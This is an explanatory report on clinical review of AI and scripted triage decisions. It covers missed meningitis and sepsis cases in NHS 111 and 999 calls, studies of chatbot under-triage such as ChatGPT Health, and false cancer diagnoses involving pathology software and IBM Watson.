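Like the two-year-old with a red feature, the callers in the top group should go to hospital without waiting for a clinician's review, because waiting would delay care for the 18 who are seriously ill. A clinician can still review the case while the family is on the way and phone to turn them back if it was clearly a false alarm, which would spare some of the others a needless trip.

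A death in Surrey shows what can happen when escalation is delayed. *Oliver Shelley*, a coroner's report (Henderson, 2026), describes how the parents of a 17-year-old rang 999, the emergency number, at 14:51 one day in July 2024. They feared meningitis and reported a non-blanching rash, vomiting and a reduced level of consciousness. The call handler, who was using the health service's triage software, NHS Pathways, could not work out which symptom to put first and asked colleagues whether the system had a meningitis pathway. The parents were promised a call within 20 minutes, but it came after an hour and 41 minutes. By then they had driven their son to hospital, where he died that night.

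The ambulance service accepted that it had broken its own procedures in handling the call, and the jury did not find that an ambulance would have saved him. But the parents had described an emergency that NICE's red flags cover exactly, and nobody needed more information before sending help.

Reassurance is the more dangerous output. An app doesn't have enough information to tell parents "This isn't meningitis," and if they believe it, they may stop the checks on their child that could have caught the error. There are normally weeks to question a false cancer finding, but with meningitis the family may have only until morning.

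Telling parents that nothing currently points to an emergency is different from ruling out meningitis, provided that the advice comes with a safety net. NICE's *Quality statement 1* describes what patients should be told when a clinician has assessed them and thinks the disease unlikely: which symptoms to look for, which changes should bring them back, and how the rash may look on their skin colour. Software can give this advice and message the parents at ten o'clock and midnight to ask whether anything has changed, which postpones the diagnosis. After a rule-out, no one plans to look again, so that decision needs a clinician first, and often one who can examine the child.

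### William Mead and NHS 111

NHS 111 is England's phone line for urgent problems that do not seem to be emergencies. Advisers without clinical training read out questions from a script called NHS Pathways, and the answers determine how soon the caller should get care and from whom. The script involves no AI, but it is used for the same kind of decision as an AI triage system, and one of its failures led to an unusually detailed official investigation.

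William Mead, who was twelve months old, died in Cornwall on 14 December 2014. He had sepsis from a group A streptococcus infection, following pneumonia, and did not have meningitis. The early course of sepsis is similarly hard to recognise, however, and it can kill as quickly. A family doctor saw him on the Friday afternoon, when his temperature was 40°C, and sent him home. On the Saturday at about 4pm his mother rang 111. According to NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016), the call lasted 14 minutes and included these questions:

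| What the script asked | What William's mother answered |
|---|---|
| Is he fighting for every breath? | No, but his breathing was slightly more laboured, and he had an inhaler |
| Is he limp or floppy? | Not floppy, but limp: a lifted arm just flopped down |
| Has he been crying for more than an hour? | For 45 minutes; he was calmer now, and staring into space |
| Has he had a fever for three days or more? | For a day and a half |

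Each answer counted as a "no". The adviser had been trained to keep to the questions and did not ask about the limp arm or the staring. The software recommended that William have a consultation within six hours.

His temperature had dropped from high to low, which can be a red flag for sepsis, but NHS Pathways was not sensitive to such a change. It also had no way to take account of his crying throughout the call, which a clinician might have recognised as the sound of a child in distress. The script processed each answer separately, although the danger lay in the combination. The investigators thought the adviser should have recognised that the call was complex and brought in a clinician.

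An out-of-hours doctor then reviewed the case by phone at 6.52pm, when William was asleep and seemed peaceful. The doctor had no access to William's records, so he could not see how often William had been to the surgery that autumn. He also didn't recognise the significance of the falling temperature. He asked whether William's mother would like to bring him to a clinic. She asked for his professional opinion, and he said to let William sleep and to ring back if they were worried over the next 12 to 24 hours. She found William not breathing at about 8.30 the next morning.

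The investigators concluded that William would probably have survived if any of the services had acted differently at the points they identified. They attributed much of the responsibility to factors outside the software. They thought the family doctor should have referred him to hospital on the Friday and that both doctors' safety-net advice was too vague. The Saturday evening call is the most instructive part of the case for anyone designing review of AI decisions. The reviewing doctor was qualified and had the authority to see the child, but he knew less about the earlier call than he could have learned from its recording, and he phoned nearly three hours after it.

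NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) describes the changes that followed. The software now includes a question about whether a baby or toddler is severely ill and has cold hands or feet. For a baby under one who is cool, cold or clammy, the least urgent advice it can give is now to go to an emergency department within an hour. For a child aged one to five who seems confused, the minimum is urgent primary care within two hours. Advisers were also to pass complex calls to clinicians sooner.

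Minimum urgency levels are a sensible fix, because no combination of reassuring answers can override them. But they cover only the signs that somebody thought to include. William had turned one 16 days before the call, so the new rule about cold babies would not have applied to him. The new rule about confusion might have applied, if the adviser had counted "staring into space" as confusion.

Gaps have continued to turn up. *Theo Tuikubulau* (Wiltshire, 2026), a coroner's report, describes a three-year-old who died of sepsis in 2022 after his mother reported that his lips had turned a little blue. NHS Pathways doesn't include a question about blue lips, and it gave the call a lower ambulance priority than a rival triage system did. Because NHS Pathways is used for every 111 call and by more than half of England's 999 services, a missing question affects most of the country.

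### Remote misses of meningococcal disease

The clearest documented case of remote triage missing meningococcal disease is that of a five-year-old London boy who died of it on 2 January 2015. *Regulation 28* (Hassell, 2015), another coroner's report, describes his mother's 999 call. The dispatcher asked whether he was awake, and she said no. Asked next whether he was conscious, she said yes, but she was panicking and had not tried to wake him. The dispatcher assumed he was asleep, did not recognise the scratches she described all over his body as a possible rash, and advised her to ring 111 instead. Hassell records in a companion report that she told the 111 call handler he was not breathing, and the handler carried on asking questions. The boy was in cardiac arrest when the ambulance arrived.

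A conversational AI system might have done better on that call. It could have connected "scratches all over" with a rash, or a limp arm with a blank stare, without a separate branch for each combination. But it could also have accepted the mistaken "yes" to a confusing question.

Remote triage has also recognised an emergency that staff at the bedside missed, but an escalation protects the patient only if whoever receives it takes it seriously. GB News' *Fresh meningitis outbreak sparks warnings coroners’ reports being ignored* (2026) describes a 15-year-old girl whom an emergency department sent home with a supposed vomiting bug. Her condition later worsened, and NHS 111 judged that she needed an ambulance urgently. The ambulance crew underestimated her illness and left her at home, and she died a few days later.

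No case of an AI system missing meningitis is well documented. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) describes the closest case, a lawsuit over another illness whose claims remain allegations. The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety, since even misses by the older services seldom become public. GB News cites an analysis by the epidemiologist Georgia Richards, who counted 504 deaths involving meningococcal infection in England and Wales from 2013 to 2024 but found only 11 deaths from the disease in coroners' warnings since 2013. Coroners could examine what callers had said to 999 and 111, but a parent's conversation with a chatbot may stay on the parent's phone, and no one investigating the death would know to ask for it.

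## Consumer chatbots tested on emergencies

Many people now describe their symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot before or instead of phoning a service like NHS 111. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbot triage, cites a survey in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot meant partly to suggest how urgently a user should see a clinician. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it.

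### The ChatGPT Health test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 vignettes (short written cases) based on 30 scenarios from 21 clinical fields. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as lack of transport, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Varying these four details produced 16 variants of each vignette and 960 responses in total.

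Three physicians independently set the correct urgency from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level, and for the other half they accepted two adjacent levels. These are the results for the vignettes with one correct level:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Chatbot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
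| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The chatbot did worst on the least and most urgent cases. It over-triaged in 64.8% of its responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting a scheduled doctor's visit, and never sent these patients to an emergency department. It under-triaged in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies (33 of 64), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

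The four emergency vignettes cover only severe asthma attacks, which account for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood.

In both the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the chatbot often identified the danger in its written reasoning. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, and in one version a blood test showed slightly raised carbon dioxide, which can mean that a patient is tiring. In one explanation, the chatbot called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but it then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised waiting. It correctly recognised early or mild ketoacidosis but recommended care outside hospital, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. This is a problem for a rule that would let software handle triage but not diagnosis.

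Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested textbook cases of stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). None of the chatbot's 128 responses under-triaged the case. One of the researchers, Girish Nadkarni, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the problems arose in cases with an "element of time". The textbook signs of meningitis tend to appear late, so the result for that disease is only partly reassuring.

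### How the description changes the advice

A friend's or relative's opinion affected the chatbot's answers in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels. The chatbot departed from its usual answer in 8 of 240 responses without such a comment and in 32 of 240 with one, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) in a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, and about 4.5 when calculated from the raw counts.

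The effect is less alarming than the ratio makes it look. Some of the comments raised a false alarm instead of playing the symptoms down, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changed answers that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The comments did not significantly change under-triage where only one level was correct. So the study doesn't show that a relative's comment can stop the chatbot recognising a clear emergency. But many serious illnesses are borderline in their first hours, and relatives do play them down, as did the father in Payne's study whose child turned out to be struggling to breathe.

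Adding blood results, vital signs and examination findings mattered more, raising accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. For a young man with a viral sore throat, the chatbot always advised staying at home when it was given a negative strep test, but without the test result it sent him to a doctor in 13 of 16 responses. Patients at home seldom have such results. The extra findings did not reduce under-triage in the emergencies, where the rate was 56.2% with them and 46.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

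Irrelevant test results also appeared to suppress ChatGPT's suicide alert, a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the American crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and in none when it included normal blood results. The researchers then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts, bringing the total to 14 vignettes, of which only four ever triggered the banner. It appeared for only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind, but in 23 of 32 responses to a patient with daily suicidal thoughts and no method. A needless banner does almost no harm, so there is little reason to show it sparingly.

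### When people do the asking

A chatbot can also fail because of what its users leave out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home, mostly web search. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, chose a level of care from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had set the correct answers.

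When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

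Even when tested without users, the models were much better at naming a possible illness than at choosing the level of care. The scoring explains part of this gap, because naming any one condition on the doctors' list counted as a correct answer. But the results give no reason to think triage is the easier task.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and participants often left it out of their final answers. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with gallstones never said where the pain was or how bad it was. Others asked narrow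 questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

In the most striking pair of conversations, two people given the scenario of a bleed around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the one who also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue, and a nurse on the phone would probably have asked about it. But a severe headache with a stiff neck could also be meningitis, so lying down was bad advice even without that clue.

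Tests without real users did not predict these failures. In several cases the models scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same illnesses, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by another language model. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases, more often than real people did, and their scores were only weakly related to real people's.

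### The dispute over the 52% figure

OpenAI criticized the ChatGPT Health study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how the chatbot performs in the real world. According to Medical Economics, the company said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving one recommendation from a single prompt.

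The journal's reviewers had made similar points in the published *Peer Review File*. One said the prompts were not typical of what a patient would write, objected to forcing the chatbot to pick one of four letters, and worried that only four vignettes were emergencies. The same reviewer later added that the figure of 960 responses overstated the size of the test, because the variations hardly changed the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard prompts to isolate the effect of each detail, and that real users, who give less complete information, were unlikely to get better advice. They acknowledged the forced format as a limitation and described the study as a stress test.

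The reviewer was right about the numbers, since 16 near-copies of one asthma case are weak evidence about emergencies in general. Bean's study partly addresses OpenAI's objection about the lack of conversation. Its participants could exchange as many messages as they liked and still chose no better than people with a search engine, though the models were older.

The most thorough retest is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compared the original prompts with versions written as a patient would write them, and compared answers restricted to a letter with free-text answers.

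| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The under-triage rate for the same four cases ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format. With the patient-style wording, every free-text answer that counted as a miss still told the patient to be seen that day. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or could not be checked. The scoring had no category for this advice, so it was recorded as "within 24–48 hours". A clinician on the team, who did not know the scores, judged two of these answers appropriate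 and safe.

Models sometimes score better when they answer in free text than when they choose a letter. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, using their own asthma case, three models chose the emergency letter in at most 24% of runs but recommended emergency care every time in free text. The researchers caution that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored, and they did not test ChatGPT Health.

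Everyday language alone did not reduce accuracy, which was highest when the models read a patient-style message and answered by choosing a letter. The rewritten messages kept every fact from the originals, whereas Bean's participants left facts out, so missing facts are probably a bigger problem than informal wording.

Results for the asthma case without measurements were poor in every format, but the clinician on the team doubted that it needed an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases the chatbot under-triaged. However, they compared the chatbot only with their own physicians' agreed answers and did not test nurses, other doctors or patients on the vignettes. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much worse the chatbot was than the help people would otherwise get.

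The 52% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The study does show that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health often responded to two illnesses that can worsen within hours as if care could wait a day or two.

### Newer models

OpenAI also objected that Bean's study used an older version of ChatGPT and said it had since corrected some of the problems, OPB reported. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would do better. In June 2026, OpenAI said that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, now matched its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). A month later, OpenAI began rolling out the health feature to American adults, having previously limited it to a small number of users.

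Independent tests of these later models show fewer misses, but still too many in the most dangerous cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of questions about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. In high-risk cases, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the drop from 52% to 8% does not measure progress.

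*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six models on vignettes and found an overall accuracy of 89%. The models recognised emergencies well but had more trouble telling routine visits from home care. But half of the vignettes were emergencies, so a model that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

Mental health remains a weak point. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of the 30 cases that needed one, Gemini in eight and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in four. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) records 23 psychiatric emergencies that chatbots under-triaged, all with high stated confidence. In the ChatGPT Health study, confidence also did not indicate whether the triage was correct, once the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty. A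 service therefore cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to decide which cases a clinician should review.

Most of these tests use single answers. *CARE-Bench* points out that a single answer cannot show whether a system changes its advice as the patient reveals more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests with scripted replies to the model's questions, which would be fairer to the chatbots. Repeating Bean's experiment with current models would be even more informative, because real people would decide what to mention.

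### Real patients

Most studies of real patients have tested purpose-built symptom checkers, which ask set questions, rather than general chatbots. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. But the under-triage rates come from three studies with fewer than 1,600 assessments in total. If meningitis were as rare as in the example of the feverish callers, a group that size would probably not include a case.

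Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, found that symptom checkers generally favour sensitivity over specificity, so they lean towards caution. They may also help people choose care. A study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Xi (2026) for 2 Minute Medicine, found that patients were less uncertain after using one and made more appropriate use of healthcare. But patients do not always follow the advice. In one study in the systematic review, 53% of those the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

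Software can also leave some cases undecided. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each level of urgency instead of writing an answer. The best model got 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases right, which Bontrup considers too inaccurate to replace existing triage software. With a 5% error margin, however, it could use a few early answers to decide whether about half of users had an emergency, and the others could go on to a full assessment. A 5% error margin would be far too high for deciding to send home a child with a fever.

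### Advice to go now and advice to wait

Triage decisions carry different levels of risk. As with the feverish child, advice to stay at home needs more checking than advice to go to hospital, which can take effect at once.

The ChatGPT Health study adds a case between staying at home and seeking emergency care, which is advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. This is an escalation for most complaints, but a patient with ketoacidosis who follows it could spend the night at home without treatment. A telemedicine service should therefore judge the advice by whether the patient would get care before being harmed. If the symptoms could fit an illness that kills within a day, a clinician should review advice to wait until tomorrow as carefully as advice to stay at home. Clear conditions for going in sooner, like those in many of the free-text answers, make the advice safer, but only if the patient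 can check for them and recognise the result.

A consumer chatbot has no clinician to do that checking. There is still a reasonable argument for letting people use chatbots at home, since most would otherwise search the web, and Bean's control group, which mostly did so, was no better at choosing a level of care. That argument does not justify a telemedicine service replacing its nurses with a chatbot, because patients would lose a nurse who might ask, for example, when a headache started.

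## A false cancer diagnosis that leads to chemotherapy

Unlike a missed meningitis, which harms the patient by delaying treatment, a false cancer diagnosis does harm through the treatment itself, because chemotherapy is dangerous even for people who need it. Several specialists normally handle a case before the first dose, but they may not catch the error because nearly all of them start from the same pathology report and few have a reason to question it.

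### From the scan to the first dose

Oncologists rarely give chemotherapy until a laboratory has found cancer in the patient's tissue. The usual route has seven steps.

| Step | What clinicians do | What software does now | Errors this step can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Find a suspicious mass | Sorts scans and marks suspicious areas | A symptom with a harmless cause |
| Biopsy | Take tissue from the mass | Very little | A mass that has disappeared or is plainly a cyst |
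| Pathology report | Examine the tissue and name the disease | Marks suspicious areas on slides | A false alarm on the scan |
| Staging | Find out how far the cancer has spread | Estimates the risk of later spread | A wrong guess about its extent |
| Case conference | Agree on a treatment | Ranks treatment options | An unsuitable plan, and a misread slide if a pathologist shows it again |
| Drug order | Choose the drugs and doses | Calculates doses | A drug that the patient's heart or kidneys can't tolerate |
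| Independent dose check | Recalculate the order | Flags doses outside set limits | A wrong dose, drug or interval |

In Germany's breast screening programme, software tags some scans as normal before radiologists read them. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. If a scan wrongly suggests cancer, the biopsy usually rules it out.

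The pathology report settles whether the patient has cancer. A pathologist examines thin, stained slices of the tissue, increasingly as scanned images on a screen instead of under a microscope, which makes it possible to work from another hospital or from home. Laboratories are adopting these systems partly because pathologists are scarce, according to LabMedica's *FDA-Cleared Digital Pathology Platform Expands Interoperability for Primary Diagnosis* (2026). Under the American rule reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 864.3700*, makers must show that diagnosis from the images is no worse than diagnosis with a microscope. Distance alone is therefore a smaller problem here than in a remote visit for a fever, where the clinician cannot physically examine the patient.

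The later steps catch many errors, but seldom a false cancer diagnosis. If staging scans find no spread, doctors naturally conclude that the cancer is at an early stage rather than doubt the report. The case conference is the best remaining chance to catch the mistake, because a pathologist may show the slide to colleagues. But if the specialists have only the written report, they discuss how to treat a cancer the patient doesn't have. The oncologist then chooses drugs to suit the reported cancer, and the pharmacist checks the dose against the patient's size and kidney function, which can't correct a wrong diagnosis. Software that calculates these doses is in the EU's highest device class, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation.

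A fresh look at the evidence does catch the error. In *A False Positive Scare*, from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, a patient says she would probably have had needless chemotherapy if her surgeon hadn't recommended another opinion. Even so, she waited seven months for an accurate diagnosis.

A second reading of the slide would not catch a mix-up of samples, because pathologists and programs can read another patient's slide correctly and still give the wrong person a cancer diagnosis. Fortune (2026) describes a lawsuit against Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, by a woman who had an unnecessary hysterectomy after such a mix-up. Only a check that the tissue belongs to the patient, such as a DNA comparison, would reveal the error. A mix-up can also give the other patient a false all-clear, though in this case privacy laws prevent the public from learning the other woman's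 outcome.

### What chemotherapy does to someone without cancer

Patients with cancer accept the risks of chemotherapy for a chance of a cure or a longer life, but a patient wrongly diagnosed with cancer takes those risks with no benefit.

The best figures on early deaths come from a study in England, *30-day mortality after systemic anticancer treatment for breast and lung cancer* (Wallington, Saxon and colleagues, 2016), which counted deaths from any cause within 30 days of the start of a patient's latest treatment cycle. The treatments were mostly chemotherapy but included newer targeted drugs.

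| Patients treated with the aim of a cure, 2014 | Treated | Died within 30 days | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 15,626 | 41 | 1 in 381 |
| Breast cancer, no symptoms | 7,565 | 14 | 1 in 540 |
| Lung cancer | 2,429 | 70 | 1 in 35 |

The women without symptoms are probably the closest match for a healthy person wrongly diagnosed with cancer. Their figure is still only a rough guide, because the cancer itself may have caused some of the deaths and an older or frailer person would face a higher risk.

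Many chemotherapy drugs suppress the bone marrow, which makes the white blood cells that fight infection. Wallington and colleagues consider the resulting sepsis probably the most important cause of treatment-related death, with the risk highest about 11 to 15 days after treatment. In *Intensity of end-of-life health care and mortality after systemic anti-cancer treatment*, 10.6% of treated patients developed sepsis at least once. The patients had advanced lung cancer, so the rate in healthy people should be lower. Depending on the drug, chemotherapy can also cause heart damage, infertility or, years later, cancer.

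Chemotherapy is much more dangerous if the supposed tumour is an infection. Advisory Board (2020), an American health-care research company, retells a doctor's account of a woman whose physicians recommended chemotherapy for liver cancer. She actually had amoebas, which can travel from the gut to the liver and form a cyst. She improved with the proper treatment. Her doctor, Graham, thinks chemotherapy would probably have killed her by letting the infection spread. He adds that the other doctors would have attributed her death to liver cancer.

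It is hard to know how common this error is, because a death from needless chemotherapy could easily be recorded as a death from cancer. In the English study, death certificates gave cancer as the underlying cause for 92% of the breast and lung cancer patients who died within 30 days, which was probably correct for most of them.

### Lisa Monk

Lisa Monk, a 39-year-old woman from College Station, Texas, had stomach pain, and a scan showed a mass on her spleen. Doctors told her that it was angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the blood vessels, and that she had about 15 months to live. Her first round of chemotherapy, in March 2023, made her vomit constantly and lose all her hair, and she wrote farewell letters to her children. At an appointment after the second round, a nurse practitioner looked through her file and fetched the doctor, who told Monk that she had never had cancer.

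This account comes from *US woman, 39, told she never had cancer after undergoing aggressive chemotherapy* (Rai, 2024), which draws on Monk's interviews with two British newspapers. The hospital's policy was to run its own test on the tissue instead of relying on the first laboratory's report. That test was clear, but according to Monk, the staff did not read the result until that April appointment. She believes she would have avoided the second round if they had read it a month earlier.

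The error was human, with no AI involved in the account. The case rests on Monk's side of the story, but it shows a weakness that would matter just as much if software had made the first diagnosis. The hospital had arranged a second reading, which was correct, but it failed as a safeguard because treatment could start before anyone had looked at the result. A second reading counts as prior review only if the pharmacy cannot release the first dose until a clinician has confirmed that the two reports agree.

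### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for patients whose cancer had already been diagnosed, using details that oncologists entered. IBM said that the software covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals worldwide used it, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

In July 2018 the medical news site STAT published the contents of internal IBM slides from the previous summer. IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Gizmodo describes one example in which IBM's Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding.

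The slides attributed the errors mostly to Watson's training. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* explains that IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had used a few hypothetical cases instead of data from real patients. The recommended treatments came from a few specialists rather than from guidelines. Software trained this way learns what those specialists would do but cannot learn whether their choices helped anyone, because hypothetical patients have no outcomes.

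Fortune (2018) reported that IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation" of the product, and that there were no known cases of harm to patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics part of its Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

Oncologists and pharmacists check for conflicts between a drug and a patient's condition, so they have a good chance of noticing a drug that is dangerous for a bleeding patient. This may help explain the lack of known harm. A false diagnosis would have been harder to notice. Watson did not check the diagnosis it was given, so it would have recommended treatment even if the patient didn't have cancer.

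### What current tools may do without a pathologist

Newer tools have narrower jobs, and American regulators have set out who must look at the slide.

| Tool | What it does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | Marks the most suspicious spot on a prostate biopsy | Read the slide first, then make the diagnosis |
| Galen Second Read | Rechecks prostate biopsies that a pathologist has called benign | Make the first diagnosis and review the alerts |
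| ArteraAI Prostate and ArteraAI Breast | Estimate the risk that a known cancer will spread | Diagnose the cancer, confirm it on the slide and approve the report |
| Genius Cervical AI | Picks out suspicious cells from a cervical smear | Review the selected cells and make the diagnosis |
| AutoPap | Sorts cervical smears | Nothing, for up to 25% of slides |

The first four rows describe AI tools that cannot diagnose cancer on their own. The federal rule in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* requires tools like Paige and Galen to be labelled as adjuncts to a complete standard evaluation of the slide. When the FDA authorised Paige in 2021, it reasoned that a pathologist would limit false positives by considering the patient's history and, if necessary, ordering more laboratory tests.

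ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA cleared in 2026, comes closest to the decision about chemotherapy. It classifies women who have had surgery for certain early breast cancers as low-risk or high-risk to help their doctors decide on further treatment. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a pathologist must have found cancer before the software runs. A pathologist then confirms the cancer on the uploaded image and approves the report before the treating doctor receives it. The developers used data from 11,935 patients with known outcomes, a much sounder basis than Watson's hypothetical cases. The pathologist's confirmation is essential because the software can't report that a patient never had cancer.

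The exception is AutoPap, an older automated system that the FDA approved for primary screening in 1998. It may mark up to a quarter of the slides it processes as needing no further review, so no human looks at them. *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, in Oncology NEWS International, describes the study of more than 25,000 slides that preceded the approval. Laboratories may not use AutoPap on slides they have designated as high-risk, according to the approval text reproduced by beudamed, a device database. LabMedica reported that Britain's screening programme later approved the same no-further-review function in a successor system.

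AutoPap can therefore clear a patient without a human reader, but it cannot give her a cancer diagnosis. In a fever visit, by contrast, it is the all-clear that a clinician needs to review first. Treating the two results differently is reasonable in cervical screening because precancerous changes usually take years to become cancer and the woman will normally have another test in the meantime, whereas a positive result can lead to surgery.

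The order in which the pathologist and the software read a slide also matters. Paige runs only after the pathologist's first reading, which keeps the software from anchoring the pathologist's judgement, according to Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026). Laboratories have reasons to prefer showing the slide and the software's result together. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, a study at three English centres, this arrangement cut the average time to a report by 30 hours at one site, and pathologists who used AI ordered fewer extra stains at all three. Patients benefit from a faster answer, but the stains are a separate source of evidence about a doubtful slide. A laboratory that gives up both the independent first reading and some of the stains relies more on the software than the word "adjunct" suggests.

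### Ninety false cancers

The number of false cancer diagnoses can depend heavily on the pathologist who reviews the software's results. Suppose software with a specificity of 99% reads 10,000 biopsies, of which 9,000 are benign. It reports cancer in 90 patients who don't have it. If the pathologist catches 95% of these errors, about 5 patients are left with a false diagnosis, compared with 45 if the pathologist defers to the software and catches only half.

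Real tools have been less specific than this. Innolitics, a consultancy that has reviewed the FDA's summaries, gives a specificity of 94.0% for Paige and 91.6% for Galen. Both figures come from prostate slides, and no laboratory uses either tool as the first reader, but they show how quickly the numbers grow:

| Specificity | False cancers from the software | Left by a careful reader (catches 95%) | Left by a deferential reader (catches half) |
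|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 94.0% | 540 | 27 | 270 |
| 91.6% | 756 | 38 | 378 |

A deferential reader behind the best software in the table leaves more false cancers than a careful reader behind the worst.

Pathologists can easily get into the habit of deferring to the software. If the 99% software also finds 950 of the 1,000 real cancers, it flags 1,040 biopsies in all and is right about 91% of them. A pathologist who agrees with every flag will be right just as often and will rarely hear about the errors. Automation bias is therefore a practical concern, and counting signatures on reports won't show whether a laboratory's pathologists check the software's findings or just agree with them.

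A careful second reading takes little time for the harm it prevents. Rereading the 1,040 flagged biopsies at ten minutes a slide takes about 173 hours and removes about 85 false cancer diagnoses, or roughly two hours of a pathologist's time for each. Most of the harm avoided is illness and permanent damage, not death. The deferential reader leaves 45 patients misdiagnosed per 10,000 biopsies. If all of them had chemotherapy and died at the rate of the symptom-free women in England, there would be one death for every 120,000 biopsies. In practice, some of the 45 would have surgery or radiotherapy instead.

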